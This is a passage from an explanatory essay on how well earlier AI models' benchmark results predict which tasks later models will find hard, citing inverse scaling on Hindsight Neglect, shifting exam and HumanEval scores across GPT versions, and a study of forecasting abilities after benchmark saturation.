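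DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their lead over the other two models was small or absent on easy problems and much larger on hard ones. This training therefore helped most on the kinds of problems where earlier models had been weakest.

Models have become good at the command-line work that earlier models could not do in the Python course. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests this kind of work.

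Cullen's finding about university assignments concerns how well models perform overall, not which assignments are harder for them. To learn whether the course's project on loops is still harder for models than its project on lists, someone would have to test current models on both, probably many times, since they may pass almost everything.

### Cases where the order changed

Models got worse at some tasks as they grew, and then suddenly better. In one such task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a decision was sensible given what the person knew at the time. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad idea, but a model that judges by the outcome will call it a good one. OpenAI reported that accuracy on this task fell as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

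In the item response formula, such a task has a negative discrimination, meaning that more able models are less likely to pass it. Anyone extending the earlier models' trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. Although the task doesn't involve code, it shows that even a pattern that is consistent across several models can fail to hold for the next one.

The order of school exam results also changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit and which are graded out of 5, GPT-3.5 got 1 in calculus and 2 in English literature, while GPT-4 got 4 in calculus and 2 in literature. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, down from GPT-3.5's 36. A right answer is worth 6 points, so the difference could be one question.

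Updates to a single model can also change its strengths and weaknesses. On the *simple evals* page, GPT-4o's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 75.9% for the August 2024 version to 68.5% for the November version. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 53.1% to 46.0%, but its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, stayed at 90.2%.

On HumanEval, o3 scored 87.4% at its default setting, compared with 96.3% for the earlier and smaller o3-mini. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. When scores are this high, how a model formats its answers could affect its score more than its programming skill does.

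### What an earlier model's failures can forecast

An earlier model's results can predict which broad kinds of task will be harder for a successor trained in a similar way. In the quiz, GPT-3.5's results by question type predicted GPT-4's almost exactly once GPT-4's total score was known. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast worked for groups of problems for a similar reason. Individual tasks are harder to predict, since GPT-3.5 solved a few LeetCode problems that GPT-4 failed.

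Forecasts become unreliable when the training method changes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to predict new models' abilities on harder tasks from the way they solved easy ones. The researchers based their predictions on a judge model's comparisons of the new models' correct solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. For models of late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was 5.3 times smaller than for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones.

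That baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. The method worked well on coding, but the researchers could test it there for only two half-years. In mathematics and science, where they could test it further back, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The experiment tested forecasts of a model's overall ability, not of which tasks would be hardest for it, but both kinds of forecast rely on new models resembling old ones.

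Even if we could perfectly predict the tasks' order of difficulty, we still couldn't predict which ones a later model will fail, because that also depends on how much performance improves overall. If GPT-3.5 passes a task 10% of the time, the pass rate would rise to 26% with a log-odds increase of 1.15, as on the quiz between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 94% with an increase of 5 over several generations.
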